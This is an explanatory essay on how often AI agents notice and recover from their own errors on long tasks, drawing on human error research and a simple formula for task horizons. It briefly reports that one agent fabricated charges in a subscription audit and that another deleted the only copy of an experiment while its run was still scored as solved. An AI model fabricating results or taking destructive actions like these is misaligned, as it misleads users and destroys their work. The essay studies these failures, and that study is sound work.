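# Do AI agents catch their own errors? Measuring error detection and recovery in long tasks

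## What counts as an error, noticing it and recovering from it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a browser or a command line, and reading the results before it acts again. Agents make errors and correct some of them without help. How often they do so matters more as people give them longer tasks, because an early error can spoil later work. Psychologists have studied the same abilities in people for decades. In *The detection of errors*, James Reason (1990) gave the usual motive, which is that nobody can guarantee that human error will be eliminated, so people who run dangerous technology need better ways to limit the effects of errors.

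*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking up a Delta flight. At step 3, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. At step 4, it typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the wrong place. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened Delta's site and resumed the query.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trace is the step-by-step record of that attempt. A step is one turn of the loop, consisting of any reasoning the agent writes down, the action it takes, and the observation that comes back. In the flight search, the error began at step 3, and the agent detected it at step 5 and recovered at step 8.

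Detection needs a definition that an outsider can apply to a trace. Duan and colleagues use the earliest step at which the agent either explicitly acknowledges the error or does something plainly aimed at correcting it. This definition doesn't presume that the agent is aware of the error. They date recovery to the earliest step at which the observed state shows that the error, or the obstruction it caused, is gone, so an agent can recover without detecting the error. In their example, a shopping agent has already established which of two products meets the requirements, but keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. It eventually ends the loop by picking the right product, without ever having remarked on the loop. About a quarter of the recoveries in their dataset, ReInBench, had no visible moment of recognition.

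Detection and recovery therefore need separate rates. The detection rate is the share of its own errors that an agent notices. The recovery rate is the share of errors whose effects disappear without outside help, whether or not the agent noticed the error.

The "effect" of an error has to include everything the error changed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was auditing someone's subscriptions across several applications. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. An agent that corrects only the post has not fully recovered, because the memo is still wrong.

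A false alarm is a report of a problem where there is none. The flight agent would have raised one if it had filled in the departure field correctly and then stopped to fix it. Any detection rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because an agent that flagged every step would miss nothing and be useless. False alarms also make human operators trust their warning systems less, as Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*.

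### Errors and failed tasks

The definition of an error is not fully settled. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) quotes a working definition from Reason's book *A Life in Error*, in which an error is any planned sequence of activities that misses its goal without the intervention of chance. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris halfway across the road hasn't made an error, and a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green doesn't deserve credit for a good shot. The definition applies to a whole sequence and depends on its result, so it is awkward to use for marking individual steps.

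Studies of agents mark either steps or states as errors, and their criteria differ. Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as an error if it meets three conditions. The step must be a decision that changes something, not a passive look at the environment. It must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and it must lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Hu and colleagues look only at failed runs and mark the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task was still solvable.

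The choice of definition matters a good deal for measurement. Under the rule that Hu and colleagues use, a wrong click that the agent fixes on the next step never becomes the marked error. That suits their study of persistent errors, but a recovery rate computed from such a sample will be lower than one computed from every error in every run. A workable general definition, borrowing from all of these, is that an error is a step that is wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that leaves something incorrect behind, whether or not anyone later corrects it.

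An error in this sense differs from a failed task. A run can contain errors and still succeed because a later step offsets them or because they don't affect the result. About a fifth of the ReInBench runs in which the agent recovered from none of its errors still completed the task. A run can also fail through a gradual build-up of weak decisions, with no single turning point, as happened in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

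Definitions of recovery differ in the same way. Duan and colleagues ask whether the agent resolved the local error. Rahman and colleagues ask whether a run with a first mistake went on to solve the task, and Hu and colleagues require the finished work to meet every criterion. An agent that fixes its first error but then fails because of an unrelated one has recovered under the first definition but not the other two. Two published recovery rates may therefore differ only because they use different definitions.

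### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The vocabulary for kinds of human error comes mostly from Reason and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly. Reason began studying error after making a slip himself. He was making tea when his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) drew on roughly 1,000 incidents and left out errors in choosing goals, making decisions or solving problems. A lapse is an intended action that is forgotten or left out, such as posting a letter. A mistake is an action that goes exactly to plan when the plan or the judgement behind it was wrong.

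Reason later linked this scheme to three levels of performance described by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based performance is practised routine that runs with little conscious control, and slips and lapses occur at this level. Rule-based performance begins when a person recognises a problem and has a ready-made solution for it. A rule-based mistake typically applies a good rule in the wrong situation, as when a family doctor assumes during a flu epidemic that a feverish child has flu and misses meningitis. Knowledge-based performance is needed when no ready-made solution exists and the person has to work one out. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose of a certain antibiotic makes a knowledge-based mistake.

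Agents make roughly comparable errors. The flight agent's choice of the address bar looks like a slip. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, describes what may be lapses, in which agents read the relevant instructions early on but much later overlook details or leave out the last steps. Rahman and colleagues report something close to a misapplied rule. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which is often sensible. But the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The run was still scored as solved. *Taxi* (2026), which examines agents hunting for security flaws in code, describes what may be a knowledge-based mistake, in which an agent's search finds no security patterns and the agent takes the empty result as confirmation that a protection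 is absent.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents without drawing on psychology. It separates errors in breaking a goal into sub-steps from errors in choosing an action when the plan is appropriate.

These categories matter here because they affect how errors can be detected. A slip creates a mismatch between what the person meant and what the person did, which a check on the action can catch. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) explain in *Prospective issues for error detection* that a mistake creates no such mismatch, because the action agrees with the intention and only the outcome can reveal the error. Norman points out that when a lapse makes someone forget both the action and the intention, little remains to alert anyone to the error. The pattern seems to be similar for agents. A mis-click or a typing error usually shows in the next screenshot,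 according to Hu and colleagues, while a misreading or a bad plan can leave every screen looking normal.

But the analogy is loose in several places, most of all on intention. People can usually say what they meant to do. The only direct evidence of what an agent meant to do is the reasoning it wrote down, which some traces lack and which may not be what produced the action. For example, a common error in *Taxi* is a tool call with a file path that doesn't exist. The same call could be a slip, if the agent had seen the right path and garbled it, or a mistake, if it had wrongly assumed such a file must exist.

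Rasmussen's levels are even harder to apply to agents, because they depend on what a person has practised, and outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, doubts that anyone can tell rule-based from knowledge-based errors even in a person's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, since one normally has to hear the person think aloud. An agent's written reasoning is at best a partial substitute for thinking aloud.

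Lapses also have different causes in agents than in people. A person forgets because their attention was elsewhere or the memory faded. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so they lost access to earlier screens. Other agents overlook an instruction that is still in their context. Both failures look like forgetting in the trace, but better storage would help only with the lost screens. The terms slip, lapse and mistake, when applied to agents, are best treated as descriptions of what the trace shows.

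### Who does the noticing

Blavier and colleagues list three ways a person's error comes to light: the person notices it, the environment reveals it, or somebody else points it out. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994), a diary study of nearly 600 errors, divides the ways people notice their own errors more finely. People may notice that the action itself feels or looks wrong, that its result does, or that they can't take the next step, as when they have the wrong key for a locked door.

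An agent's errors can be noticed in several ways. The agent may reread its work and find the flaw. The environment may return an error message, in which case the fault is called loud; a quiet fault returns a plausible but wrong result instead. A test suite, a set of automatic checks on a program, may fail. A colleague may object, or a monitor, a separate program or model that reads the trace during the run, may flag a problem. Self-detection covers only errors the agent itself recognises, so it excludes cases where a monitor stops the run, even if the outcome is good.

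Some cases fall in between and are harder to classify. When an agent runs the tests and reads that one has failed, the agent chose to look, but the test detected the error. Rahman and colleagues record whether each acknowledgement came from the agent's own reflection or was a reaction to an error the environment printed. This seems right, because a detection rate that combines the two can rise just because the software prints more error messages.

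Self-checks can also run at the wrong level. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept repeating the request as the passenger grew more confused. On Norman's account, the driver's speech monitoring was checking how well the word was spoken, and it was spoken correctly. Similarly, an agent that confirms its command ran without an error hasn't checked whether it was the right command.

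### The claim and its three readings

Rahman and colleagues argue that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake. Such failure, they write, "is not primarily a problem of error frequency". On this view, failure to notice errors limits the length of task an agent can finish reliably. They call their findings on recovery and self-detection directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the work.

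*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* offers other explanations. This short essay draws on its author's time at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. The essay suggests that long tasks may demand more judgement or more specialised expertise. They also have more steps, each with some chance of failure. They take models further from the conditions they were trained in, and a model that then sees its own earlier errors may make more. Finally, they require managing time and resources, which models do badly. The essay doesn't list missed errors as a separate hypothesis, but its remark that models often double down on failing approaches comes close.

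The claim is also really three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The claim may mean that missed errors limit agents more than the total number of errors does. Uncorrected errors harm a run, and their number depends on both how many errors the agent makes and how many it catches and fixes. An agent that makes ten errors and fixes five is left with as many as one that makes five and fixes none. Testing the claim therefore requires more than a low detection rate. We also need to know how often agents err per step, on both short and long tasks, and whether the error rate or the detection rate has changed as agents improved. If newer agents finish longer tasks mainly because they make fewer errors, this version of the claim is doubtful, even if they overlook most of the errors they do make.

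Noticing errors may hold agents back more than repairing them does. An ordinary trace is weak evidence on this question, because an agent that neither mentions an error nor fixes it might have been unable to do either. Blavier and colleagues describe a scheme that separates detection, identification and recovery. A person can know that something is wrong without knowing what, and can know what is wrong without being able to undo it. Giving an agent the information it lacks can show which stage failed. Hu and colleagues restart agents from states that already contain an error and compare what happens when the agents get no hint, are told only that an error exists, or are told where it is. If an agent recovers once it knows that an error exists, noticing was the weak step. If it still can't fix the error when told where it is, better noticing won't save the run.

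The remaining reading is that agents fall short more because they check their own work badly than because nothing around them checks it. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of coding and computer-use agents is some evidence against this. The coding agents mostly overlooked their own mistakes but still solved most of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what their reasoning had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but seldom solved the task. However, coding and computer use differ in much besides feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the tests contributed. Measuring that would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without outside checks.

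## How often people catch their own errors

Published figures for how often people notice their own errors range from 86%, in an experiment on searching a database, to zero, among nurses giving out medicines. Some of that spread exists because errors are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. But much of it comes from the methods, since someone has to decide what counts as an error and whether the person noticed it. A psychologist listening to someone think aloud, an observer sitting behind two pilots, and a pilot writing up an incident days later will produce different lists.

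### Solving problems aloud

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that the psychologist C. M. Allwood published in 1984, in which sixteen people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud shows what each person is trying to do, so the researcher can count errors that the person fixes within seconds as well as those that remain in the answer. Overall, participants detected 69% of their errors, according to *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a thesis on pilots' errors that reviews the earlier experiments.

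The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of error. About 62% of the errors were execution errors, such as a botched calculation, which are roughly equivalent to slips. Another 21% were errors in the method of solution, 9% were skipped steps and 5% were errors of higher-level mathematics. Alexander gives detection rates of 87% for execution errors and 52% for errors of method. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, gives 83% and 48%, and adds that people caught a quarter of the higher-level mathematics errors and none of the skipped steps.

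A rough test of the two accounts is how closely each matches the overall detection rate of 69%. If each type's detection rate is weighted by its share of the errors, with Panko's figures used for the rarer types, Alexander's rates give a total of 66% to 68% and Panko's give 63% to 65%. The ranges allow for the remaining 2% of errors, which were miscellaneous. Alexander's figures fit better, but not by enough to settle which account is right. In both accounts, people caught execution errors far more often than errors of method.

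As a result, the mix of errors left in the finished solutions was very different from the mix people had made. According to Panko, who counts 327 errors in the study, execution errors were six in ten of the errors made but only 29% of those that remained. Skipped steps were less than a tenth of the errors made but also 29% of those that remained. Anyone who inspects only finished work will therefore see few slips and could easily conclude that people seldom make them, because the inspector can't see how many were caught along the way.

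An earlier experiment on the same sort of task produced a much lower rate. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while solving two statistics problems, and told ten to check their work in various ways after each substep. Participants detected 25 of 56 errors, or 45%. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, but people strongly tended to follow them mechanically or superficially. With samples this small, the difference between 45% and 69% may not mean much, but it does suggest that nobody should quote a single "human detection rate", even for statistics problems.

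Thinking aloud may also change the behavior being measured. Russo, Johnson and Stephens compared people who talked through four tasks with people who did them silently. Talking changed accuracy on two of the tasks, simple addition and choosing between gambles, and generally slowed people down. A person who has to put each step into words might notice more errors than usual, or might make more because of the extra mental load. Asking people afterwards what they had been thinking was also unreliable, because they forgot or made up a substantial amount on all four tasks.

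### What gives an error away

Allwood sorted the moments when people detected errors into three kinds. In the first, a person suddenly realised or suspected that they had made a particular error, though not always straight after making it. In the second, a person questioned a result because it looked odd, without knowing what was wrong. In the third, a person checked their work as a matter of routine, with no reason to suspect an error.

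By Alexander's figures, people caught 64% of all execution errors through sudden realisation, 22% through suspicion and 2% through routine checks. For errors of method, the figures were 23%, 26% and 5%. In the earlier experiment by Allwood and Montgomery, the most common sign of an error was a calculation that produced an extreme value. People can recognise such a value as extreme only if they know roughly what the answer should be.

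Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, a thesis on air traffic control, concludes that training and instruction can change routine checking, because it depends on how a person approaches a problem. Sudden realisation and suspicion depend more on how easily a person can see the current state of the task, so better displays and feedback are more likely to help.

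Antonio Rizzo and colleagues applied the same scheme to a larger set of errors in 1987. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving problems with a database system, and they detected 1,097 of the 1,277 errors they made. In one condition, the tasks varied in complexity over four sessions but required the same database operations, so that people could learn to perform them automatically. In the other, people looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record. The table shows the percentages that Alexander reports for each type of error. The figure before each slash is for the varied tasks, and the figure after it is for the same-record searches.

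| How the error came to light | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden realisation | 72 / 82 | 42 / 82 | 15 / 29 |
| Suspicion at an odd result | 4 / 4 | 35 / 10 | 57 / 37 |
| Routine check | 7 / 5 | 9 / 3 | 10 / 2 |
| Never | 16 / 5 | 14 / 6 | 18 / 32 |

The bottom row only partly fits the usual summary that people catch their slips and miss their mistakes. The summary holds for knowledge-based mistakes in the same-record searches, where people missed about a third of them but only one slip in twenty. On the varied tasks, people missed all three types of error at nearly the same rate. Rizzo and colleagues thought that people working something out for the first time spend most of their attention on the plan, which leaves less for watching what they do. If so, people can catch slips easily only when the rest of the task is under control.

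How people noticed their errors differed consistently by type of error. They mostly recognised slips at once, and mostly noticed knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked wrong. If a task returns no visible result, or returns it a week later, a person who makes a knowledge-based mistake loses the cue that revealed most of these mistakes in this experiment.

People sometimes detect an error before they see its result. Bove notes that skilled typists often know they have hit a wrong key before they see the letter, because the movement felt wrong. Psychologists have studied these fast reactions in laboratory experiments on typing and simple choices, and have recorded the brain's electrical activity as people make errors. But Alexander found this work of limited use for understanding cockpit errors. The experimenters had deliberately restricted the errors people could make, and participants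 mostly worked at their own pace with little else to attend to.

Abigail Sellen's diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, covers a much wider range of everyday life. Alexander gives a breakdown from Sellen's 1990 account, in which 75 people wrote down their errors and how they noticed them. People noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% because something stopped them from going on. Another person had to step in for 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people notice them differently, usually when something reminds them of what they had meant to do.

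The percentages describe how people noticed the errors they noticed. An error can enter a diary only if the person who made it finds out about it, so the diary has no record of errors that nobody noticed. A detection rate would have to count those errors too, so we can't infer from the 15.6% that people catch about 84% of their own everyday errors. People also have to bother to write an error down, and they are probably less likely to record a mistyped letter than a kettle put away in the fridge.

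### Counting errors at work

Pilots' incident reports show a similar gap. American pilots can report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and in return the authorities waive penalties for many unintentional violations. Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights and kept 245 that described a specific crew error and how it was discovered. Where she could tell who noticed the error, air traffic controllers caught it in 53% of cases, the pilot who made it in 24%, and the other crew member in 19%.

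The 24% figure likely understates how often pilots catch their own errors, because a pilot who dials in the wrong altitude and corrects it a second later has nothing to report. Alexander notes that pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for violations that a controller has already seen, which inflates the controllers' share. The database is roughly a collection of errors that were not caught immediately, so it gives little information about how many were. Slips made up only a fifth of the errors, which Alexander took as a sign that pilots usually catch them early. That is plausible, but the low share of slips in the reports is only indirect evidence.

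Cockpit observation doesn't depend on what pilots choose to report. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) describes an archive of such observations from regular airline flights. The airlines had to guarantee confidentiality, because crews who feared repercussions would have flown by the book while being observed. Across more than 4,500 flights, observers recorded about three errors per flight, and crews failed to detect or didn't respond to about 45% of them. *Error Management Training* (Thomas, 2005), citing two observational studies from 2004, also says that up to half of crew errors go undetected.

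Most errors had no recorded consequence. In Merritt and Klinect's archive, about 6% of errors led to another error and 19% put the aircraft directly into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude, for a total of 25%. Crews didn't notice or act on 45% of errors, so at least a fifth of all errors got no response and had no recorded consequence.

Berman and Dismukes (2010), also observing from the cockpit, report a far lower figure in *Designing a Better Error Trap*. On 60 flights by three airlines, they recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure, and crews caught and corrected 18% of them. The share was more than 35% for deviations in operating the aircraft, about 14% for errors in using checklists, and about 6% for lapses in monitoring.

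These crews probably did not do as much worse as their lower detection rate suggests. Berman and Dismukes recorded about 15 deviations per flight, five times the number of errors per flight in the archive. Many were lapses such as failing to announce on time that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, an announcement that came late or not at all 137 times. Berman and Dismukes accept that some of these omissions were sensible choices by a busy pilot. There is also little left to correct once the moment for the announcement has passed. Because the observers counted far more things that could be caught, they recorded more catches despite the lower detection rate. Their crews corrected about 2.7 deviations per flight, while crews in the archive can have dealt with no more than about 1.7 errors per flight.

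Observers also can't always tell when someone has noticed an error. Berman and Dismukes couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's error or had noticed it and kept quiet. The distinction matters because captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of the captains'. Berman and Dismukes attribute the gap to the difficulty of challenging a captain, so first officers may have noticed more errors than they pointed out.

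Observers can also see errors where there are none. For *The Investigation of Human Error in ATM Simulation* (2002), Isaac, Duchenne and colleagues watched air traffic controllers handle about six hours of simulated traffic, then interviewed them about anything that had looked wrong, 101 events in all. After hearing the controllers' explanations, they reclassified 15 events as correct and 68 as deliberate adjustments, most of them common working practices. One controller, for example, had seemed slow to send an aircraft back to its route, but was waiting two minutes to combine two instructions in one radio call. Only 17 of the events were errors. The controllers detected and recovered from half of these, missed 45%, and detected one without recovering from it.

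Seventeen errors are too few to support a firm rate. The simulator is also a problem, since 16 of the 39 contributing circumstances that Isaac and colleagues identified had to do with the simulation itself. The interviews are the more useful part of the study. Without them, anyone counting every apparent deviation would have listed about six times too many errors and concluded that controllers ignore nearly all of them.

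Observers tend to miss other people's slips. Bove describes an experiment in which pilots watched a film of a routine flight and tried to spot the crew's errors. They found few, and those were mainly rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. A viewer can recognise a bad decision from general knowledge of flying, but often has to know what a pilot meant to do to recognise a slip. If people catch most of their slips and observers miss many of them, observation will tend to understate how many of their own errors people catch.

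Pugh, Law and Cohen (2020), in *Use of error management theory to quantify and characterize residents' error*, reviewed video recordings of 20 surgical trainees performing a simulated hernia repair. The trainees made 314 errors, an average of nearly 16 each, and failed to notice almost half of them during the operation. They resolved most of the errors they did notice. For these trainees, at least, noticing errors seems to have been harder than fixing them, although the errors they noticed may also have been easier to fix.

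In the most extreme case, a 1962 hospital study by Barker that Alexander summarises, an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving medicines, and the nurses noticed none of them. Extrapolating to a full year, the investigators estimated about 51,000 errors, compared with 36 incident reports filed by staff.

The figure of zero out of 93 covers only doses that a nurse had omitted, given wrongly or given at the wrong time. It leaves out errors that nurses corrected before giving a dose, such as picking up the wrong bottle and putting it back. The result is still striking, but the working arrangements explain much of it. Nurses updated patients' records from a medication card and never checked them again against the doctor's original order, so nothing in this routine would have revealed an error on the card. When a patient did badly because of a wrong dose, staff could blame the illness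 or a reaction to the drug. More than a third of the errors were omitted doses, which leave no trace for staff to notice.

Most research on spreadsheets examines finished files, which contain only the errors that survived. Panko describes a partial remedy in which several people inspect the same spreadsheet and researchers estimate from the overlap in their findings how many errors they all missed. Suppose one inspector finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second inspector found half of what the first one found, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would then be 30. Together they found 25 different errors, leaving about five. Panko warns that the estimate will usually be too low if it ignores the type of error, because an omission that one inspector misses is likely to be missed by the other too.

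### Experts and beginners

The evidence partly supports both the view that experts make fewer errors and the view that they make plenty but recover better. *Recovery at the edge of error*, a study of critical-care doctors in the laboratory and on the job, found that senior doctors and residents all made errors, detected some and recovered from them. The senior doctors corrected an error as soon as they detected it, and were better at detecting errors when this required combining several facts about the patient. The residents recovered more slowly, and the errors they noticed were more often procedural.

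Practice seems to help people detect their own errors, even over a short period. According to Alexander, the people in Rizzo's experiment improved from session to session as they learned to interpret the system's feedback and form clearer intentions. This fits the finding about senior doctors, because someone who knows what a normal result looks like is more likely to notice an odd one.

Experts also seem to leave more errors uncorrected. Bove cites a simulated air traffic task in which people with more expertise tolerated more errors that had no consequences. Merritt and Klinect similarly say that pilots may acknowledge an error but not respond because they think it is harmless or expect to catch it later. A researcher who assumes that people who didn't respond to an error didn't notice it will therefore count experts' good judgement as a failure to detect errors. The 45% figure from the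 airline archive combines errors that people didn't notice with errors they noticed but didn't respond to.

Experts also prepare for errors before they happen. D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed 100 air traffic controllers in 2001, and 65% said they always try to have a back-up plan before giving an aircraft its first instruction. Bove reports that the more experienced controllers were more likely to say this. A controller with a second plan ready can recover quickly if the first turns out to be wrong, but it's hard to say whether this is better recovery or better planning. None of these studies measures how much of experts' advantage comes from making fewer errors and how much from catching more. That would require counting both the errors made and the errors caught by the same people on the same tasks.

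### Omissions and wrong plans

The premise that people catch most of their slips holds up fairly well when a practised person has a clear intention and sees the result of each action straight away. Under conditions like these, people caught at least 83% of their execution errors in statistics, and 84% to 95% of their slips and lapses in the database experiment. The participants also worked at their own pace, which people often can't do in a cockpit or an operating theatre. No comparable count exists for real work, because the people counting miss so many slips.

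Even experimental rates may overstate how often people catch lapses. James Reason averaged Allwood's results with those of Rizzo's group and a related study, and found that people detected 86% of their skill-based errors. Alexander objects that this category combines slips and lapses, so a high average could hide a low detection rate for lapses. Allwood's participants caught none of the steps they had skipped, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

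Omissions are hard to notice because most checking starts from an action, and someone who forgets to turn a dial has no particular reason to look at the needle. Alexander's pilots most often found lapses, their own and their colleagues', during a routine check of the instruments. They found 17 of the 36 lapses with a known cue this way. Discovery often came late, partly because routine checks follow a schedule, and the aircraft may already have climbed through its assigned altitude by the time of the next one.

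A controller whom Bove interviewed described guiding a small aircraft towards its final approach during a quiet period when his wife rang to say that her car had broken down on the motorway. Then another controller rang about an emergency flight. By the end of the second call, the aircraft had flown past the point where it should have turned. He realised this only when the pilot asked whether to turn soon. Since then, he has asked pilots to report at set distances, so that their calls will remind him if he has forgotten an aircraft.

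Wrong plans are hard to notice because the action matches the intention. For example, a pilot who mishears an instruction to climb, and then climbs as he understood it, can check every instrument and find nothing wrong. Alexander considers it impossible for the pilot to detect such an error alone. The controller can, because he knows both the instruction and what the aircraft is doing.

Sometimes people discover that a plan was wrong only when it is too late to correct it. One captain in Alexander's reports was waiting for the automatic voice that calls out the last few feet of height before landing, so that he wouldn't raise the nose too early. He didn't know that the system skips these calls when the aircraft is descending too fast, and he realized his mistake only when the aircraft landed very hard. Any count would include this as a detected error, even though he could no longer recover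 from it.

People can also look directly at evidence of an error without noticing it. In a ship simulator study by van Eekhout and Rouse, which Alexander reviews, 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a supertanker's engine room. They sometimes missed errors because what they saw partly matched what they expected, and they continued without looking for contrary evidence. Berman and Dismukes saw an airline captain in the cockpit look directly at a switch that was off and report it as on.

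Whether people catch their own errors may depend more on how confident they are in their plan than on how difficult it is. Alexander's pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based mistakes (errors in working out a new problem) themselves, but only 3 of the 29 mistakes in which they misapplied a familiar rule. This surprised Alexander, because earlier research had suggested that knowledge-based mistakes are the hardest to notice. She thinks pilots who are improvising know they might be wrong and keep looking for signs of it, while pilots following a well-tried rule feel no need to. The numbers are small and the reports are a skewed sample, so this is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

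Pointing out a wrong plan doesn't always help either. Panko recalls that he and a colleague, Halverson, watched students build spreadsheets in teams. The teams were very good at removing errors that were obvious to everyone once one member mentioned them. With other errors, the rest of the team often ignored a member's correct warning, so the error was detected but not fixed. Panko and Halverson named these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess nobody believed.

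## How catching errors lengthens the tasks an agent can finish

An agent can finish a long task by making few errors or by correcting most of the errors it makes. A short formula shows how the two trade off. It is too simple to predict a real agent's performance, but it shows why the same improvement in error catching can help one agent a lot and another very little.

### Success without correction

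Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of making an error on each step, and a single error ruins the task. It gets one step right with probability 1 − p, and n steps in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.02, the agent finishes a 100-step task about 13% of the time.

The task horizon at success rate s is the number of steps at which (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to s. Solving for n gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

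With an error rate p of 0.02, the 50% horizon is about 34 steps. This horizon is roughly 0.69/p for small p, so halving the error rate doubles it. The 80% horizon is 11 steps, just under a third of the 50% horizon, and that ratio is the same whatever the error rate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but write it as ln(s)/ln(p) because their p is the chance of getting a step right. They argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy per step looks minor, but it lengthens the 50% horizon from 34 steps to 69. They explicitly assume that accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself.

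The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same assumptions in 2023 to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and LeCun argued that each token carries some risk of taking the answer permanently outside the set of correct answers. LeCun (2024) repeats the argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, giving the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the risk per token, and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He concedes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence between errors is "a very strong assumption".

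Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra behind LeCun's formula is right, but questions whether errors are unrecoverable in a system that can check its output and try again. If the system can recover from them, success may fall much more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 4% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 2%, but it finishes about 51% of its 100-step tasks, instead of the 13% it would finish with a 2% error rate on every task, because the errors are concentrated in tasks it would mostly have failed anyway. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that dependence can also lower success, and they give a more general formula that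 replaces the constant p with a hazard rate, the chance of failing at each step given no failure so far. That rate can change during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), for example, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last.

### Adding detection and repair

Now let the agent notice a share d of its errors and repair a share r of those it notices. It repairs dr of its errors overall, and the residual error rate, the rate of errors that it never puts right, is:

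u = p(1 − dr)

Replacing p with u in the earlier formulas gives the new success rate and horizon. People in the database experiment noticed 86% of their errors, so if they had also fixed every error they noticed, their dr would have been 0.86. An agent that caught errors this well, with p still at 0.02, would have a residual error rate of 0.0028. It would finish about 76% of its 100-step tasks, and its 50% horizon would grow from 34 steps to 247.

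Agents may fall well short of this. Duan and colleagues found that agents on web tasks recovered from 66 of 201 errors, or 33%. With the same 2% error rate, that recovery rate would give a horizon of about 51 steps. Some of those recoveries involved no visible detection, so it is better to use a measured recovery rate in the formula than a detection rate multiplied by a repair rate.

Raising dr from 0.86 to 0.93 doubles the horizon again, to about 495 steps, because it halves the share of errors left unrepaired, from 14% to 7%. Halving p to 0.01 while leaving dr at 0.86 has the same effect, since the agent ends up with the same number of unrepaired errors.

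### When checking damages correct work

A false alarm can lead an agent to spoil something that was right. Let f be the chance of a false alarm on a correct step, and h the chance that the agent's response to a false alarm does damage. The residual error rate becomes:

u = p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)fh

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own business agent, gives an equivalent formula. Suppose the agent raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps and introduces an error in a tenth of those cases. That adds about one new error every 200 steps, which is more than the agent was leaving unrepaired before, and success on the 100-step task falls from 76% to about 46%.

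| Error rate p | Share repaired dr | False-alarm rate f (h = 0.1) | Residual error rate u | Success at 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 13% | 34 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.0028 | 76% | 247 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.0014 | 87% | 495 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.0014 | 87% | 495 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.0077 | 46% | 90 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.0063 | 53% | 110 |
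| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.0064 | 53% | 109 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.025 | 0.0053 | 59% | 132 |

Catching more errors helps much less when the agent also raises false alarms. Even an agent that repaired all its original errors would have a horizon of only about 141 steps, because it would still spoil some correct work.

Checking helps overall only if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if p·dr > (1 − p)fh. With the values used here, the break-even error rate is about 0.6% per step, and an agent that errs less often than that would do better not to check. So checking that helps a weak model could harm a stronger one, unless the stronger model's false alarms are also rarer or less damaging.

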